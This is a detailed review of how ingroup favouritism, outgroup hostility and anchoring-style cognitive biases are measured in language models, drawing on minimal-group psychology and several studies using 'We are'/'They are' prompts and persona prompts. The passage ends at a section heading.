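# Intergroup Bias and Cognitive Bias in Language Models: How They Are Measured and Where They Come From

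## Group bias, cognitive bias and how a language model is trained

Language models are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. They learn to do this from text that people wrote, and their output shows some of the biases that psychologists first described in people. One is intergroup bias, a systematic difference in how a speaker describes or treats an ingroup ("us") and an outgroup ("them"). Another is cognitive bias, a systematic departure from a stated standard of rational judgment, caused by something that should not affect the judgment.

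Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, collected examples of intergroup bias by giving language models the opening words of a sentence and letting them finish it. A version of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, continued "We are" with "a group of talented young people who are making it to the next level". OPT-IML, a model from Meta, continued "They are" with "just a bunch of dumb" and then an obscenity. These two sentences are very little evidence of bias on their own, and another model in the same study followed "They are" with warm praise. Any bias lies in how often a model produces each kind of sentence over a thousand attempts.

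In the anchoring effect, a classic example of a cognitive bias, people's estimates move toward a number they saw beforehand, even an irrelevant one. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked participants what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Each participant first watched a wheel of fortune give a number between 0 and 100, then said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, and then gave an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 from the wheel, and 45 in the group that got a 65. To test a language model for the same effect, a researcher only has to put a number in the prompt, the text that the model receives.

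### The minimal group experiments

In the 1960s, a prominent explanation of hostility between groups was realistic group conflict theory, associated with the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. It holds that groups turn against each other when their interests clash, as when two teams want a prize that only one can win. Henri Tajfel and his collaborators wanted to know whether people would favour their own group without such a clash. Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact*, describes their plan to start with groups that meant almost nothing and add features one at a time until discrimination appeared. People already discriminated in the starting groups, before the researchers had added any features.

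Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots they had seen on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each of them privately which group they belonged to, such as "overestimators" or "the Klee group". The participants thought the groups were based on their answers, but the experimenters had sorted them at random. Each participant then divided money between pairs of other people, knowing only each person's code number and group. Participants did not meet the other members and could not award money to themselves.

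Participants choose between options that serve competing motives. In Otten's example, a participant could give 12 points to an ingroup member and 11 to an outgroup member, or 11 and 9. The 12/11 split gives the ingroup member more, gives the two people more in total, and is closer to equal. The only advantage of 11/9 is that the ingroup member leads by two points instead of one.

Tajfel, Billig and colleagues reported in 1971 that participants favoured their own group, though a concern for fairness pulled many of their choices toward an even split. Accounts differ on how far participants would go to widen the gap between the groups. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, wrote that the size of the lead mattered more to participants than the ingroup's profit, while Otten says only that this happened "in some instances". The favouritism itself is the safer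 finding to rely on. It also appeared when the experimenters told participants that the sorting was random, so a feeling of kinship with people who like the same painter cannot be the whole explanation.

Tajfel and Turner built social identity theory on these results. A person's social identity is the part of their self-image that comes from the groups they feel they belong to. People want to think well of themselves, and how good a group looks depends on which groups it is compared with, so a person can gain some self-respect by putting their own group ahead of another. In the experiment, the two groups could differ only in money, which would explain why anyone gave up a point to widen their group's lead. Tajfel and Turner expected this only when the person identifies with the group, the situation allows a comparison, and the outgroup seems worth comparing with.

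Critics soon suggested that participants had simply heard talk of groups, guessed that the experimenters wanted favouritism, and complied. Tajfel and Turner answered that few participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and that those few did not always act on it. They also asked why a mere hint should prompt competition so much more easily than cooperation. That is a fair question, but asking it concedes that the set-up may have caused some of the favouritism. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique, takes the objection further. The experiment removes everything people normally use to decide how to divide things, such as merit, need and past dealings, and leaves them with a group label and a page of options that contrast the groups. Favouritism under those conditions may be a poor guide to how people behave when they know more.

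*Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025) found favouritism in every country, though the size of the effect varied a good deal. A colour-identification task sorted 1,850 people into groups, and they then chose repeatedly between a selfish option and one that left them slightly worse off but benefited another player. The odds of the generous choice were about 4.6 times as high when the other player belonged to the ingroup. This figure is an odds ratio, the odds of an outcome in one condition divided by its odds in another, so 1 means no difference. Participants had first competed against an outgroup member for a bonus, so the groups were not strictly minimal and some of the effect may come from real rivalry.

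None of this automatically applies to a language model. Social identity theory explains group bias through self-esteem, but text can favour "us" without self-esteem being involved. In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) account for this by defining bias in a model as output that a reader could plausibly take for favouritism or hostility if a person had written it.

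### Favouring one's own and harming others

Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argues that loyalty within a group and hatred of outsiders are separable. The sociologist William Graham Sumner had written in 1906 that the two grow together, out of the same conflicts, and much later research took this for granted. Some of Brewer's evidence comes from a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa that she and Donald Campbell published in 1976. Almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as honesty and trustworthiness, but there was essentially no correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much social distance it kept from outsiders.

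Brewer also draws on the minimal group experiments. When participants hand out penalties instead of rewards, she reports, the favouritism almost disappears, as if people were happy to give their own group more but reluctant to hurt the other. Otten reads the evidence the same way. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues disagree, citing a 2017 meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton in which a few studies confirm the asymmetry and others do not. The original 1971 abstract also mentions favouritism in distributing "real rewards and penalties". The East African data seem to support Brewer's distinction more firmly.

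Brewer discusses the conditions under which favouritism can turn into hostility, one of which is perceived threat. In a 1998 study of Black South Africans, Duckitt and Mphuthing found that those who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes toward Afrikaners, but not toward English-speaking whites.

Favouritism can do harm even when it involves no hatred. Greenwald and Pettigrew argue in *With malice toward none* (2014) that helping members of an advantaged group produces unequal treatment at least as readily as harming members of a disadvantaged one. If a landlord waives the deposit for people from his home town, outsiders pay more even if he bears them no ill will.

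Researchers who study text measure the two separately. Ingroup solidarity means that text about the ingroup is positive more often than text about the outgroup. Outgroup hostility means that text about the outgroup is negative more often than text about the ingroup. Since a sentence can also be neutral, a model can show one without the other. Suppose a model writes 1,000 "We are" sentences and 1,000 "They are" sentences, and that 400 of the "We are" sentences and 250 of the "They are" sentences are positive, while 100 of each are negative. The odds of a positive sentence are 400 to 600 for "us" and 250 to 750 for "them", so the odds ratio for ingroup solidarity is 2. The odds of a negative sentence are 100 to 900 for both, so the odds ratio for outgroup hostility is 1.

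"Hostility" is a strong word for what Hu and colleagues measured. They used an automatic classifier to sort sentences by tone, and it labeled a polite apology, "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience", as negative. A difference in the rate of negative sentences is therefore a difference in tone, which may be much milder than the hatred Sumner had in mind.

### What makes a judgment biased

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people answer hard questions about probability and quantity with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work well. They compared this to judging distance by eye. People judge sharp objects to be near and blurred ones to be far, which is generally right, but in poor visibility the same rule makes them overestimate distances. Anyone who knows the rule can predict the direction of the error. Such systematic errors are called biases, and they remain in the average over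 many people, while random errors tend to cancel out.

Calling an answer an error requires a standard to compare it with, and sometimes that standard is the true answer. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The product is 40,320. Both medians were far too low, and the first was more than four times the second, even though the order of the numbers does not affect their product.

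Where nobody knows the answer, probability theory may still fix how two answers should relate. In another experiment participants read short personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Some learned that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, tells the reader to take the odds before reading the sketch and multiply them by a factor for how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. The sketch is the same for everyone, and so is that factor. It follows that the odds in one condition should exceed the odds in the other by

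(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = (7/3)² ≈ 5.44,

whatever the sketch contains. Participants in the two conditions gave essentially the same probabilities.

Detecting the bias in the wheel of fortune experiment takes even less information, since nobody has to look up the membership of the United Nations. Two groups answered the same question and only chance gave them different numbers, so their estimates should have roughly agreed. A framing effect, where a choice changes because the same facts are worded differently, is inconsistent in the same way, whichever choice is better.

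A number is irrelevant only if the person answering has reason to think so. Tversky and Kahneman's participants had that reason because they watched a wheel spin to produce the number. Someone who sees a number in an ordinary question might sensibly suppose that the writer had a reason for including it, and adjust their answer a little. This problem is more serious in tests on language models, because a text prompt can state that a number is random but cannot show the wheel spinning.

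Intergroup bias has no comparable standard. A participant can choose 11 and 9 over 12 and 11 on every page without being inconsistent or making an arithmetic mistake. Someone may find the choice unfair, but that is a moral objection and needs a moral argument. Similarly, there is no correct proportion of cheerful sentences for a language model to produce after the words "We are".

### How human habits can enter a model

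Developers usually train a chatbot in stages, and most of what it learns from human writing comes from the first stage. Given a stretch of text, the program assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a base model. Given "They are", a base model picks a next token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the sentence is finished.

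This procedure teaches a model people's writing habits along with facts. If people complain after "They are" more often than after "We are", a model that predicts their writing well will also produce more complaints after "They are". Hu and colleagues checked four large collections of mostly web text, the kind developers use for training, and found both ingroup solidarity and outgroup hostility in all four.

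The source of anchoring is less obvious. Some human writing records anchored judgments, such as haggling over a price or a forecast that stays close to last year's figure, and a model might learn the pattern from these. But a base model also predicts from the preceding text, and in real documents, numbers that appear close together are often related. A model could therefore learn to favor answers near a number in the prompt even if no human author had ever anchored. Both explanations are guesses until someone alters the training and measures whether the bias changes.

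Base models are awkward to use, so developers train them further. Instruction tuning trains the model on pairs of instructions and suitable answers. Preference tuning uses judgments of which answers are better. One version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people evaluate answers, a second model learns to predict their evaluations, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted evaluations. Direct preference optimisation makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, without using the second model.

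These later stages can change a base model's habits and can also add new ones that come from the people who write the example answers and compare the outputs. Raters might mark down insults about an outgroup but still reward a confident estimate that was influenced by an irrelevant number. There is no strong reason to expect the same tuning to move both kinds of bias in the same direction.

Researchers look for both kinds of bias in much the same way, wherever the bias comes from. They write two prompts that differ in one element, such as "We" or "They" for group bias and 10 or 65 for cognitive bias, and compare the answers over many repetitions. Swapping numbers isolates the bias better than swapping pronouns does. "They" can refer to a pair of shoes, and "We are" often opens a company's description of itself on the web, so some of the difference in tone between the "We" and "They" prompts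 may have little to do with how people regard other groups.

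## What models write after "We are" and "They are"

The 77 models that Hu and colleagues tested range from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Google's first Gemma, released in early 2024. Newer models have replaced nearly all of them, so their scores are out of date. But later researchers have reused the method, keeping the two openings and changing the models, the language or the way of scoring the sentences.

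### The sentence-completion test

For a base model, the whole prompt is "We are" or "They are". The model generates up to 50 more tokens, choosing each partly at random, so repeated runs give different sentences. Hu and colleagues discarded any sentence with fewer than ten characters or five words, and any that shared a run of five words with another. They continued until they had 1,000 sentences for each prompt.

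The filter removed 40–70% of the raw output for most models, and it usually cut more "We are" sentences than "They are" sentences. For example, Hu and colleagues kept 40% of the smallest GPT-2's "We are" sentences and 56% of its "They are" sentences. If a model wrote "We are proud to announce" a hundred times, the filter would remove almost all of those sentences. The scores therefore reflect the variety of what a model writes after each opening and give little weight to its stock phrases.

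A sentiment classifier then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Such a program learns from texts that people have labelled. This one was a version of RoBERTa, an earlier language model, trained on Twitter posts, which are about as long as the test sentences.

The last step was a pair of logistic regressions for each model. A logistic regression estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each of several factors. The one for ingroup solidarity was

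log-odds(positive) = α + β₁ × ingroup + β₂ × TTR + β₃ × length.

Here "ingroup" is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence. TTR, the type-to-token ratio, is the number of different words in the sentence divided by its total number of words, so it drops when a model repeats words. The equation includes TTR and sentence length because clumsy text may get a different label for reasons unrelated to groups. The odds ratio for ingroup solidarity is e raised to the power β₁. For outgroup hostility, the outcome is a negative label, and "They are" sentences are coded as 1.

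Bare prompts worked for 56 of the models, which meant running 112 regressions. A few of those would look significant by chance, so Hu and colleagues divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 112 and accepted only p-values below 0.0004.

### How large the difference is

Across those 56 models, most of them base models, the pooled odds ratio was 1.93 for ingroup solidarity and 2.15 for outgroup hostility. All but four models showed solidarity, and all but six showed hostility.

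Hu and colleagues describe the first figure by saying that a "We are" sentence was 93% more likely to be positive. This is easy to misread because the 93% refers to odds, not probability. If 30% of "They are" sentences are positive, for example, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.93 gives odds of about 0.83 for "We are" sentences, which is a probability of 0.83 ÷ 1.83, or about 45%. A 93% increase in the probability itself would give 58%.

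The real numbers are close to this example. Based on counts in the supplement by Hu and colleagues, about 48% of the sentences after "We are" were positive and 12% were negative. After "They are", neutral sentences were the most common, and positive sentences still outnumbered negative ones, by about 32% to 22%.

An odds ratio also doesn't show how much negative text a model writes. Gemma-7B had one of the highest ratios for outgroup hostility, 8.42, yet only 147 of its 1,000 "They are" sentences were negative and 477 were positive. The ratio is so high because just 20 of its "We are" sentences were negative. OPT-66B, an older model from Meta, had a ratio of only 2.01 but wrote 358 negative "They are" sentences, more than twice as many as Gemma.

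For comparison with people's writing, Hu and colleagues took sentences with the same openings from the four collections of web text and scored them in the same way. The pooled odds ratios were 1.68 for solidarity and 1.70 for hostility. Solidarity did not differ significantly from the human figure for 44 of the models, and hostility did not for 42. This is limited evidence that those models match people, because 2,000 sentences give only a rough estimate, which is compatible with many values. When Hu and colleagues put all the sentences into one regression, solidarity and hostility were both significantly lower in the human text than in the models' text. The human figures also depend on the web pages sampled. Solidarity was 1.36 in one collection and 1.97 in another, and hostility ranged from 1.43 to 2.21.

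### Whether the difference is about groups

"We are" and "They are" open different kinds of writing, so a difference in tone might come from the subject matter. Hu and colleagues checked this with a topic model, which sorts texts into subjects by the words they share. It divided the output of 51 models into 60 topics, and the two kinds of sentences did fall into different topics. When the regressions controlled for topic, 44 of the 51 models still showed ingroup solidarity (average odds ratio about 2), and 37 still showed outgroup hostility (average about 2.34).

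The averages understate how much controlling for topic mattered. With that control, the odds ratio for hostility fell from 6.08 to 3.92 for LLaMA-30B and from 2.31 to 1.68 for the smallest OPT model. The odds ratio for solidarity changed much less in both. At least in some models, a good part of the apparent hostility to "them" seems to be a difference in what the sentences are about.

The adjusted figure may not be the right one, though, because controlling for topic can remove too little or too much. Sixty topics is a coarse division, so a single business topic could include both a company's advertisement for itself and a customer's complaint about another company. And if a model brings up crime whenever it writes about "them", that change of subject is part of how it treats the outgroup, but a regression that controls for topic removes it.

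Another check better addresses the problem that "they" may not refer to people. Hu and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 prompts that named a political or social group, such as "As Cambridge students, we are" and "As Cambridge students, they are". Both prompts are about the same people, and only the pronoun changes. The odds ratios were in line with those from the bare prompts. In a separate experiment on training data, they tried other openings, such as "We believe" and "They believe", with similar results. The check with named groups deserves considerable weight, although it would be more convincing on more than one small model.

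It leaves open why people write more warmly in the first person. Someone who writes "we" in public is often applying for, selling or defending something. A company that praises itself online is literally favouring its ingroup, and a model that has learned from such pages will show ingroup solidarity as the test defines it. Whether to call that a social identity bias depends on how much of the psychology the term is meant to imply.

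Hu and colleagues also repeated the scoring with ten other methods and found broad agreement, so the results are unlikely to come from a quirk of RoBERTa. Some of these methods used word lists, which assign each word a fixed rating, and combined the ratings of the words in a sentence. One of them, VADER, rates text from −1 to 1. The agreement doesn't show what the scores mean, because the tools classify much the same things as negative. For example, the apology for an inconvenience, which RoBERTa labelled negative, also gets a negative score from VADER (−0.23).

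### Chat models need a different prompt

A chat model has learned to answer messages, so it may reply to "We are" instead of completing it. GPT-4 typically replied that the user's text seemed to have been cut off. When Hu and colleagues asked for help finishing the sentence, it wrote nearly the same sentences each time, and making the choice of tokens more random did not make them more varied. Of ten samples they print, four describe "we" as ready for any challenge that comes our way.

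They solved this by opening the prompt with a sentence drawn at random from C4, one of the four collections of web text, and then telling the model to write a sentence starting with "We are" or "They are". The C4 sentences gave the model something to write about, and because they were random, they should not favour either pronoun on average.

With this prompt, most odds ratios were below 2, and many were not significantly different from 1. GPT-4's were 1.04 for solidarity and 1.00 for hostility, so neither bias was measurable. Hu and colleagues also compared preference-tuned models with their base versions and found that both biases were weaker after tuning. They suggest that human feedback may reduce the bias models pick up from training data.

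That may be right, but the comparison has a serious weakness. The base models got the bare prompt and the preference-tuned models got the prompt with context, so the two groups differed in both tuning and prompt. A few models could answer both prompts, and changing only the prompt made a large difference to their results. In Hu and colleagues' tables, solidarity in text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model, drops from 2.61 with the bare prompt to 1.29 with context. Hostility in an instruction-tuned Gemma drops from 8.66 to 1.27. Solidarity in Google's text-bison instead rises from 0.96 to 1.54.

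One possible reason is that the context gives "they" something to refer to. After a sentence about garden furniture, "They are" is likely to continue with the furniture. If so, the prompt with context is a weaker test of group bias than the bare prompt, and a ratio near 1 is weaker evidence that the model lacks that bias.

Hu and colleagues also tested base models with a made-up conversation in which a new speaker asks for help completing the sentence. Some models showed less solidarity than with the bare prompt, and all of them showed much more hostility than solidarity. The conversations before the request were often negative about other groups, which may explain the hostility. Scores from this kind of test depend on both the model and the prompt.

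### Real conversations

People rarely start a chat by typing only "They are", so Hu and colleagues checked whether the pattern also appears in ordinary use. They searched two public collections of conversations: WildChat, which has more than half a million with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has a million with 25 models. They took every sentence that began with "We are" or "They are", about 20,800 by models and 4,600 by users, and scored them as before.

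| Text | Ingroup solidarity (odds ratio) | Outgroup hostility (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models, bare prompt | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Human web text | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Models in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users in real conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

The models showed both biases. Users were about as favourable to "us" as the models were, and clearly more negative about "them". Hu and colleagues' separate figures for WildChat and LMSYS firmly support only the finding about "them". Users had the higher hostility ratio in both collections, but their solidarity ratio was higher than the models' in WildChat (2.17 against 1.71) and lower in LMSYS (1.55 against 1.92).

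ChatGPT's score of 1.71 for solidarity in WildChat is a little surprising, because some of those conversations were with GPT-4, which had shown no effect in the controlled test. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may pick up bias from what users write, or that the effects of tuning may weaken over a long conversation. Another possible explanation is that people ask chatbots to write things for them. A request for a bakery's "About us" page, for example, will produce cheerful sentences beginning with "We are" because the task calls for them. The analysis covers single sentences without the requests behind them, so it can't separate these explanations. It does show that the difference in tone reaches people who use chatbots and isn't only a product of an unusual two-word prompt.

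### Newer models and a model as judge

Prama and colleagues (2025) ran the test on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1, Gemma 2, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1. They also had the models write as conservatives and liberals, but the results here are from the default setting, which assigned no political identity. The prompt asked for a distinct and creative sentence starting with "We are" or "They are".

They scored the sentences with a judge, a language model that follows written instructions for rating text. A judge can in principle rate favouritism or hostility directly, whereas a sentiment classifier measures only tone. The instructions summarised social identity theory and set a scale from 0, for a neutral or inclusive sentence, to 100, for strong ingroup favouritism or strong outgroup hostility. A model's solidarity score is the average rating of its "We are" sentences, and its hostility score is the average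 rating of its "They are" sentences.

To choose the judge, Prama and colleagues had people score 500 of the sentences and compared five models' scores with the human ones. GPT-4.1 came closest, differing by 12.6 points on average. DeepSeek 3.1 was furthest off, at 27.8 points.

| Model | "We are" score | "They are" score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.8 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 74.8 | 60.5 |
| Grok 3 | 69.6 | 60.4 |
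| Gemma 2 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.1 | 63.6 |

Prama and colleagues conclude that all five models show ingroup solidarity and that all except DeepSeek show outgroup hostility. The table doesn't support the exception, since DeepSeek's score for "They are" sentences is well above GPT-4.1's. The score rates one set of sentences by itself, so no point on its 0 to 100 scale marks where bias begins. An odds ratio compares the tone of two sets, and a ratio of 1 marks that point. GPT-4.1's score of 84.8 therefore doesn't conflict with GPT-4's odds ratio of 1.04.

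The scores also seem implausibly high. Among the published examples, "We are the chosen people destined to lead others" has a score of 85, which is about GPT-4.1's average for all the sentences it wrote after "We are". Yet the samples Prama and colleagues print from GPT-4o, a related model, are sentences like "We are the architects of our future" and "They are growing tomatoes in their backyard". Either the five models wrote very different sentences from these, or the judge gave high scores to harmless ones.

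The judge's average error doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 tended to score too high or was too high and too low about equally often. Errors in both directions would mostly cancel over a thousand sentences, but if GPT-4.1 tended to score too high, they would not, and the three-point gap between Gemma's two scores would mean very little. GPT-4.1 also scored its own output in one row of the table.

To check this without a judge, Prama and colleagues used labMT, a word list that rates words for happiness from 1 to 9. The "We are" sentences averaged 0.47 points higher than the "They are" sentences. Words such as "fear", "enemies" and "blame" were more common after "They are", and "proud" and "freedom" after "We are". But the list rates "we" as a happy word, and every "We are" sentence contains it, so some of the 0.47-point difference would remain even if the other words were identical.

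These results are decent evidence that large chat models from 2025 still wrote about "us" and "them" in different words, but they don't reliably show how strong the bias was or which of the five models was most biased.

### The same test in Chinese

All of these results are for English. In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test in Mandarin on ten models from Chinese developers, including Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's ERNIE and DeepSeek-V3. They used eight sentence openings, both alone and with the names of 240 social groups in the form "As X, we are" and "As X, they are". To stop chat models from refusing or asking what was meant, they put a neutral sentence from the web before the instruction. They used the same set of these sentences for both pronouns, which improves on fresh random contexts because any effect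 of the context is then the same for both.

Three classifiers voted on each of the 297,600 responses. Two were commercial sentiment tools and the third was DeepSeek-V3, whose label was used when all three disagreed. On 200 sentences that three of the researchers labelled by hand, the vote matched their label 83.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the ten models under test, so it helped classify its own responses, though the other two classifiers could outvote it.

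Nearly all the odds ratios were above 1, so the direction was the same as in English. Most of the effects were small, and Liu and colleagues note that many of the ratios lay between 1.0 and 1.2. If 30% of "They" sentences are positive, a ratio of 1.2 means that 34% of "We" sentences are positive, compared with 45% at the pooled English ratio. The base models were the exception, showing clearly more outgroup hostility than ingroup solidarity, and the base version of Qwen3-8B showed no solidarity at all. That model's ratios also varied by the kind of group named in the prompt, and were typically above 1.4 for nationality and race but near or below 1 for ethnicity.

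Liu and colleagues also measured toxicity, because a sentence can be negative without being offensive, as when it criticises a policy. They used Perspective, an automatic tool that rates from 0 to 1 how rude or disrespectful a comment is. "They" sentences scored higher in nearly all the models, by about 0.01 to 0.04, which most people would probably not notice in any single answer. These differences persisted more than the differences in sentiment, which were often smaller in the instruction-tuned models.

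In Chinese conversations from WildChat, the English pattern was reversed. The users' odds ratios were close to 1, and ChatGPT's replies had ratios about twice as high for both biases. Liu and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it covers OpenAI's models, not the Chinese models they tested. Even so, it is some evidence against the idea that chatbots mainly reflect the bias of the people they talk to, because the users in this sample showed hardly any.

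### A 2026 test with matched identities

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, returned to English and to open models (two sizes of GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B). They mainly studied what happens inside the models, but they also compared what the models wrote. Each prompt combined a pronoun with a stated identity, such as a religion, a profession or a political view. For each model, they took 75 pairs of prompts that differed only in the ingroup or outgroup wording, and let the model continue each prompt for 30 tokens.

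They scored the continuations with the labMT list, leaving out the prompt so that the word "we" in it couldn't affect the score. The "we" continuations were happier in all four models, by a statistically significant margin. The average gap was a little under half of the typical spread among continuations in three of the models, and about four fifths of it in Llama-2, so many "they" continuations were still happier than many "we" continuations. Because each pair shares an identity, this test addresses the complaint about shoes and company websites better than the bare prompts do, and on more models than the Cambridge students used. But all four are base models older than GPT-4.1, and a current chatbot might behave quite differently.

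## What changes when a model is given an identity

When a prompt doesn't give the model an identity, the word "we" refers to no particular group. A persona prompt, such as "You are a Republican", assigns the model a group, so Republicans become the ingroup and Democrats the outgroup. To measure the effect, researchers ask the same question with no identity, with one identity and with the opposite one. They need the answers without an identity because models already have leanings, so a model that rejects a conservative statement when prompted as a Democrat might have rejected it without the persona.

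### Cultural and political questionnaires

*I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024) tested three chat models on individualism and collectivism, values that psychologists associate with Western and East Asian cultures respectively. The questionnaire had eight individualist statements, such as "One should live one's life independently of others", and nine collectivist ones. The models rated each statement from 1 to 9, 100 times, in six languages. They were given the persona of someone who attached "extremely more importance" to one of the two values, which was individualism in English, French and German, and collectivism in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

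When given a persona, the models agreed more with that persona's values and less with the other values, and the decrease was much larger than the increase. For ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), agreement rose by an average of 1.15 points and fell by an average of 3.96. The decrease was 3.45 times the increase for ChatGPT, 5.18 times for Gemini and 1.84 times for Llama 2. Dong and colleagues conclude that negativity toward the outgroup was stronger than favouritism toward the ingroup.

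The scale can explain most of that difference. Without a persona, ChatGPT already agreed with both sets of values, with averages between 6.7 and 8.1, so its ratings had much more room to fall than to rise. In English, individualism rose from 7.00 to 8.49, 75% of the way to the maximum, and collectivism fell from 7.37 to 3.41, 62% of the way to the minimum. Across the six languages, the ratings moved an average of 71% of the available distance upward and 61% of the available distance downward, so by this measure the outgroup shift was no larger than the ingroup shift. Rejecting a value is also much milder than disliking the people who hold it.

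Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o with six statements typical of Republicans and six typical of Democrats. The scale went from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

| Identity in the prompt | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 |
| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 |

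When GPT-4o was given a Republican persona, its agreement with the Republican statements rose by 2.43 points and its agreement with the Democratic ones fell by 2.97. The shifts were smaller for the Democratic persona, partly because agreement with the Democratic statements could rise by only 0.57 points. Each prompt combined a party label with a description, which for the Republican persona included the view that the government should provide fewer services and leave things to the free market. When the researchers used only the label or only the description, the shifts were in the same direction but much smaller.

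Dong and colleagues suggest correcting a model's political lean by giving it the identity it disfavours. Without an identity, GPT-4o's average for the Democratic statements was 3.96 points higher than for the Republican ones. An instruction not to discriminate on political grounds reduced this gap to 3.00. The Republican persona reduced it to 1.44, but the gap now favoured the Republican statements. The standard deviation of the answers to the Democratic statements also rose from 0.57 to 1.89, so the persona clearly agreed in some answers and clearly disagreed in others, even though its averages were near zero.

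The same method came closer to balance with GPT-3.5, where the averages reported in *I Am Not Them* imply that the gap fell from 3.67 to 0.17. But the method doesn't guarantee that the two leanings will cancel, so a developer would have to measure the result for each model. Someone who wants a balanced answer also probably doesn't want a Republican's answer, even if its average score is close to zero.

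### Writing as a liberal or a conservative

A questionnaire only records agreement with statements that someone else wrote. Prama and colleagues had their five models write new sentences beginning with "We are" and "They are", as a liberal or as a conservative in US politics. GPT-4.1 again scored the sentences. These are the average hostility scores, out of 100, for "They are" sentences in four of the models:

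| Model | No identity | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok 3 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

Both identities raised the scores, and the conservative one raised them more. For "We are" sentences, though, the liberal persona usually scored at least as high as the conservative one (92.2 against 76.3 in Llama 3.1). When the prompt also told the model to write about the opposing party, hostility rose by a further 9.1% on average for liberal personas and 7.7% for conservative ones.

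A good part of the increase over the default setting probably comes from the model writing about different subjects. Prama and colleagues looked at which words were closest in meaning to "they" as each persona used it. These included "lovely" and "dancing" when the model had no identity, and "hypocritical" and "intolerant" when it had a political one. A sentence about dancers has no outgroup to be hostile to, so the persona gave the model an outgroup to write about as well as a hostile attitude toward it.

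The comparison between liberal and conservative personas avoids this problem, since both wrote about politics. It still depends on GPT-4.1 judging a conservative's complaint by the same standard as a liberal's. The conservative sentences also scored 0.25 points lower on the labMT happiness list, but words like "poverty" and "violence" lower that score whether or not the sentence blames anyone. The liberal persona's lead in ingroup solidarity reversed in OLMoE, a smaller open model, where the conservative persona scored 41.5 and the liberal one 20.0.

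### When both people have an identity

A persona may give a group low scores because their identities differ, or because the model gives that group low scores under any persona. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) separated these possibilities in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* by varying both identities. They used 6,050 short accounts of events that had made someone feel a particular emotion, such as sadness after dozens of job rejections. The prompt gave one identity to the model (the perceiver) and one to the person in the account (the experiencer). The model predicted how strongly the experiencer felt the emotion, from 0 to 100. The identities covered four racial or ethnic groups, 21 nationalities and five religions.

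Hou and colleagues averaged the predictions for each pair of identities and calculated

gap = (average for ingroup pairs − average for outgroup pairs) ÷ standard deviation across pairs.

A positive gap means that the model predicted stronger feelings when perceiver and experiencer belonged to the same group. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 1.73 for race or ethnicity, 2.40 for nationality and 1.97 for religion. Multiplying these by the published standard deviations gives about 27, 29 and 37 points on the 100-point scale. Two other small models, from Mistral and Qwen, mostly had smaller positive gaps. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the gaps were close to zero, and the one for religion was slightly negative. The scores can't be compared exactly between models because each is divided by that model's own spread, so a model that predicts nearly the same intensity for everyone can still have a gap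 of 1.

Some differences had little to do with a general preference for the ingroup. Llama-3.1-8B tended to predict weaker feelings for Asian experiencers than for others, regardless of the perceiver. Among nationalities, its average prediction was lowest for a Palestinian perceiver and an Israeli experiencer, and also low for a Ukrainian perceiver and a Russian experiencer. The low averages for these two pairs seem to reflect particular conflicts described in the training text.

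The gaps depended heavily on how the persona prompt was worded. One prompt that required strict adherence to the persona raised Llama-3.1-8B's nationality gap from 2.40 to 3.78, or from about 29 points to about 74. In the 70B model, the same prompt moved the religion gap further below zero, from −0.19 to −1.20. Hou and colleagues compared models with one another and did not collect ratings from human readers of each identity, but it is hard to believe that ordinary readers would rate a foreigner's sadness 74 points below a compatriot's.

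### Following a similar agent into a wrong answer

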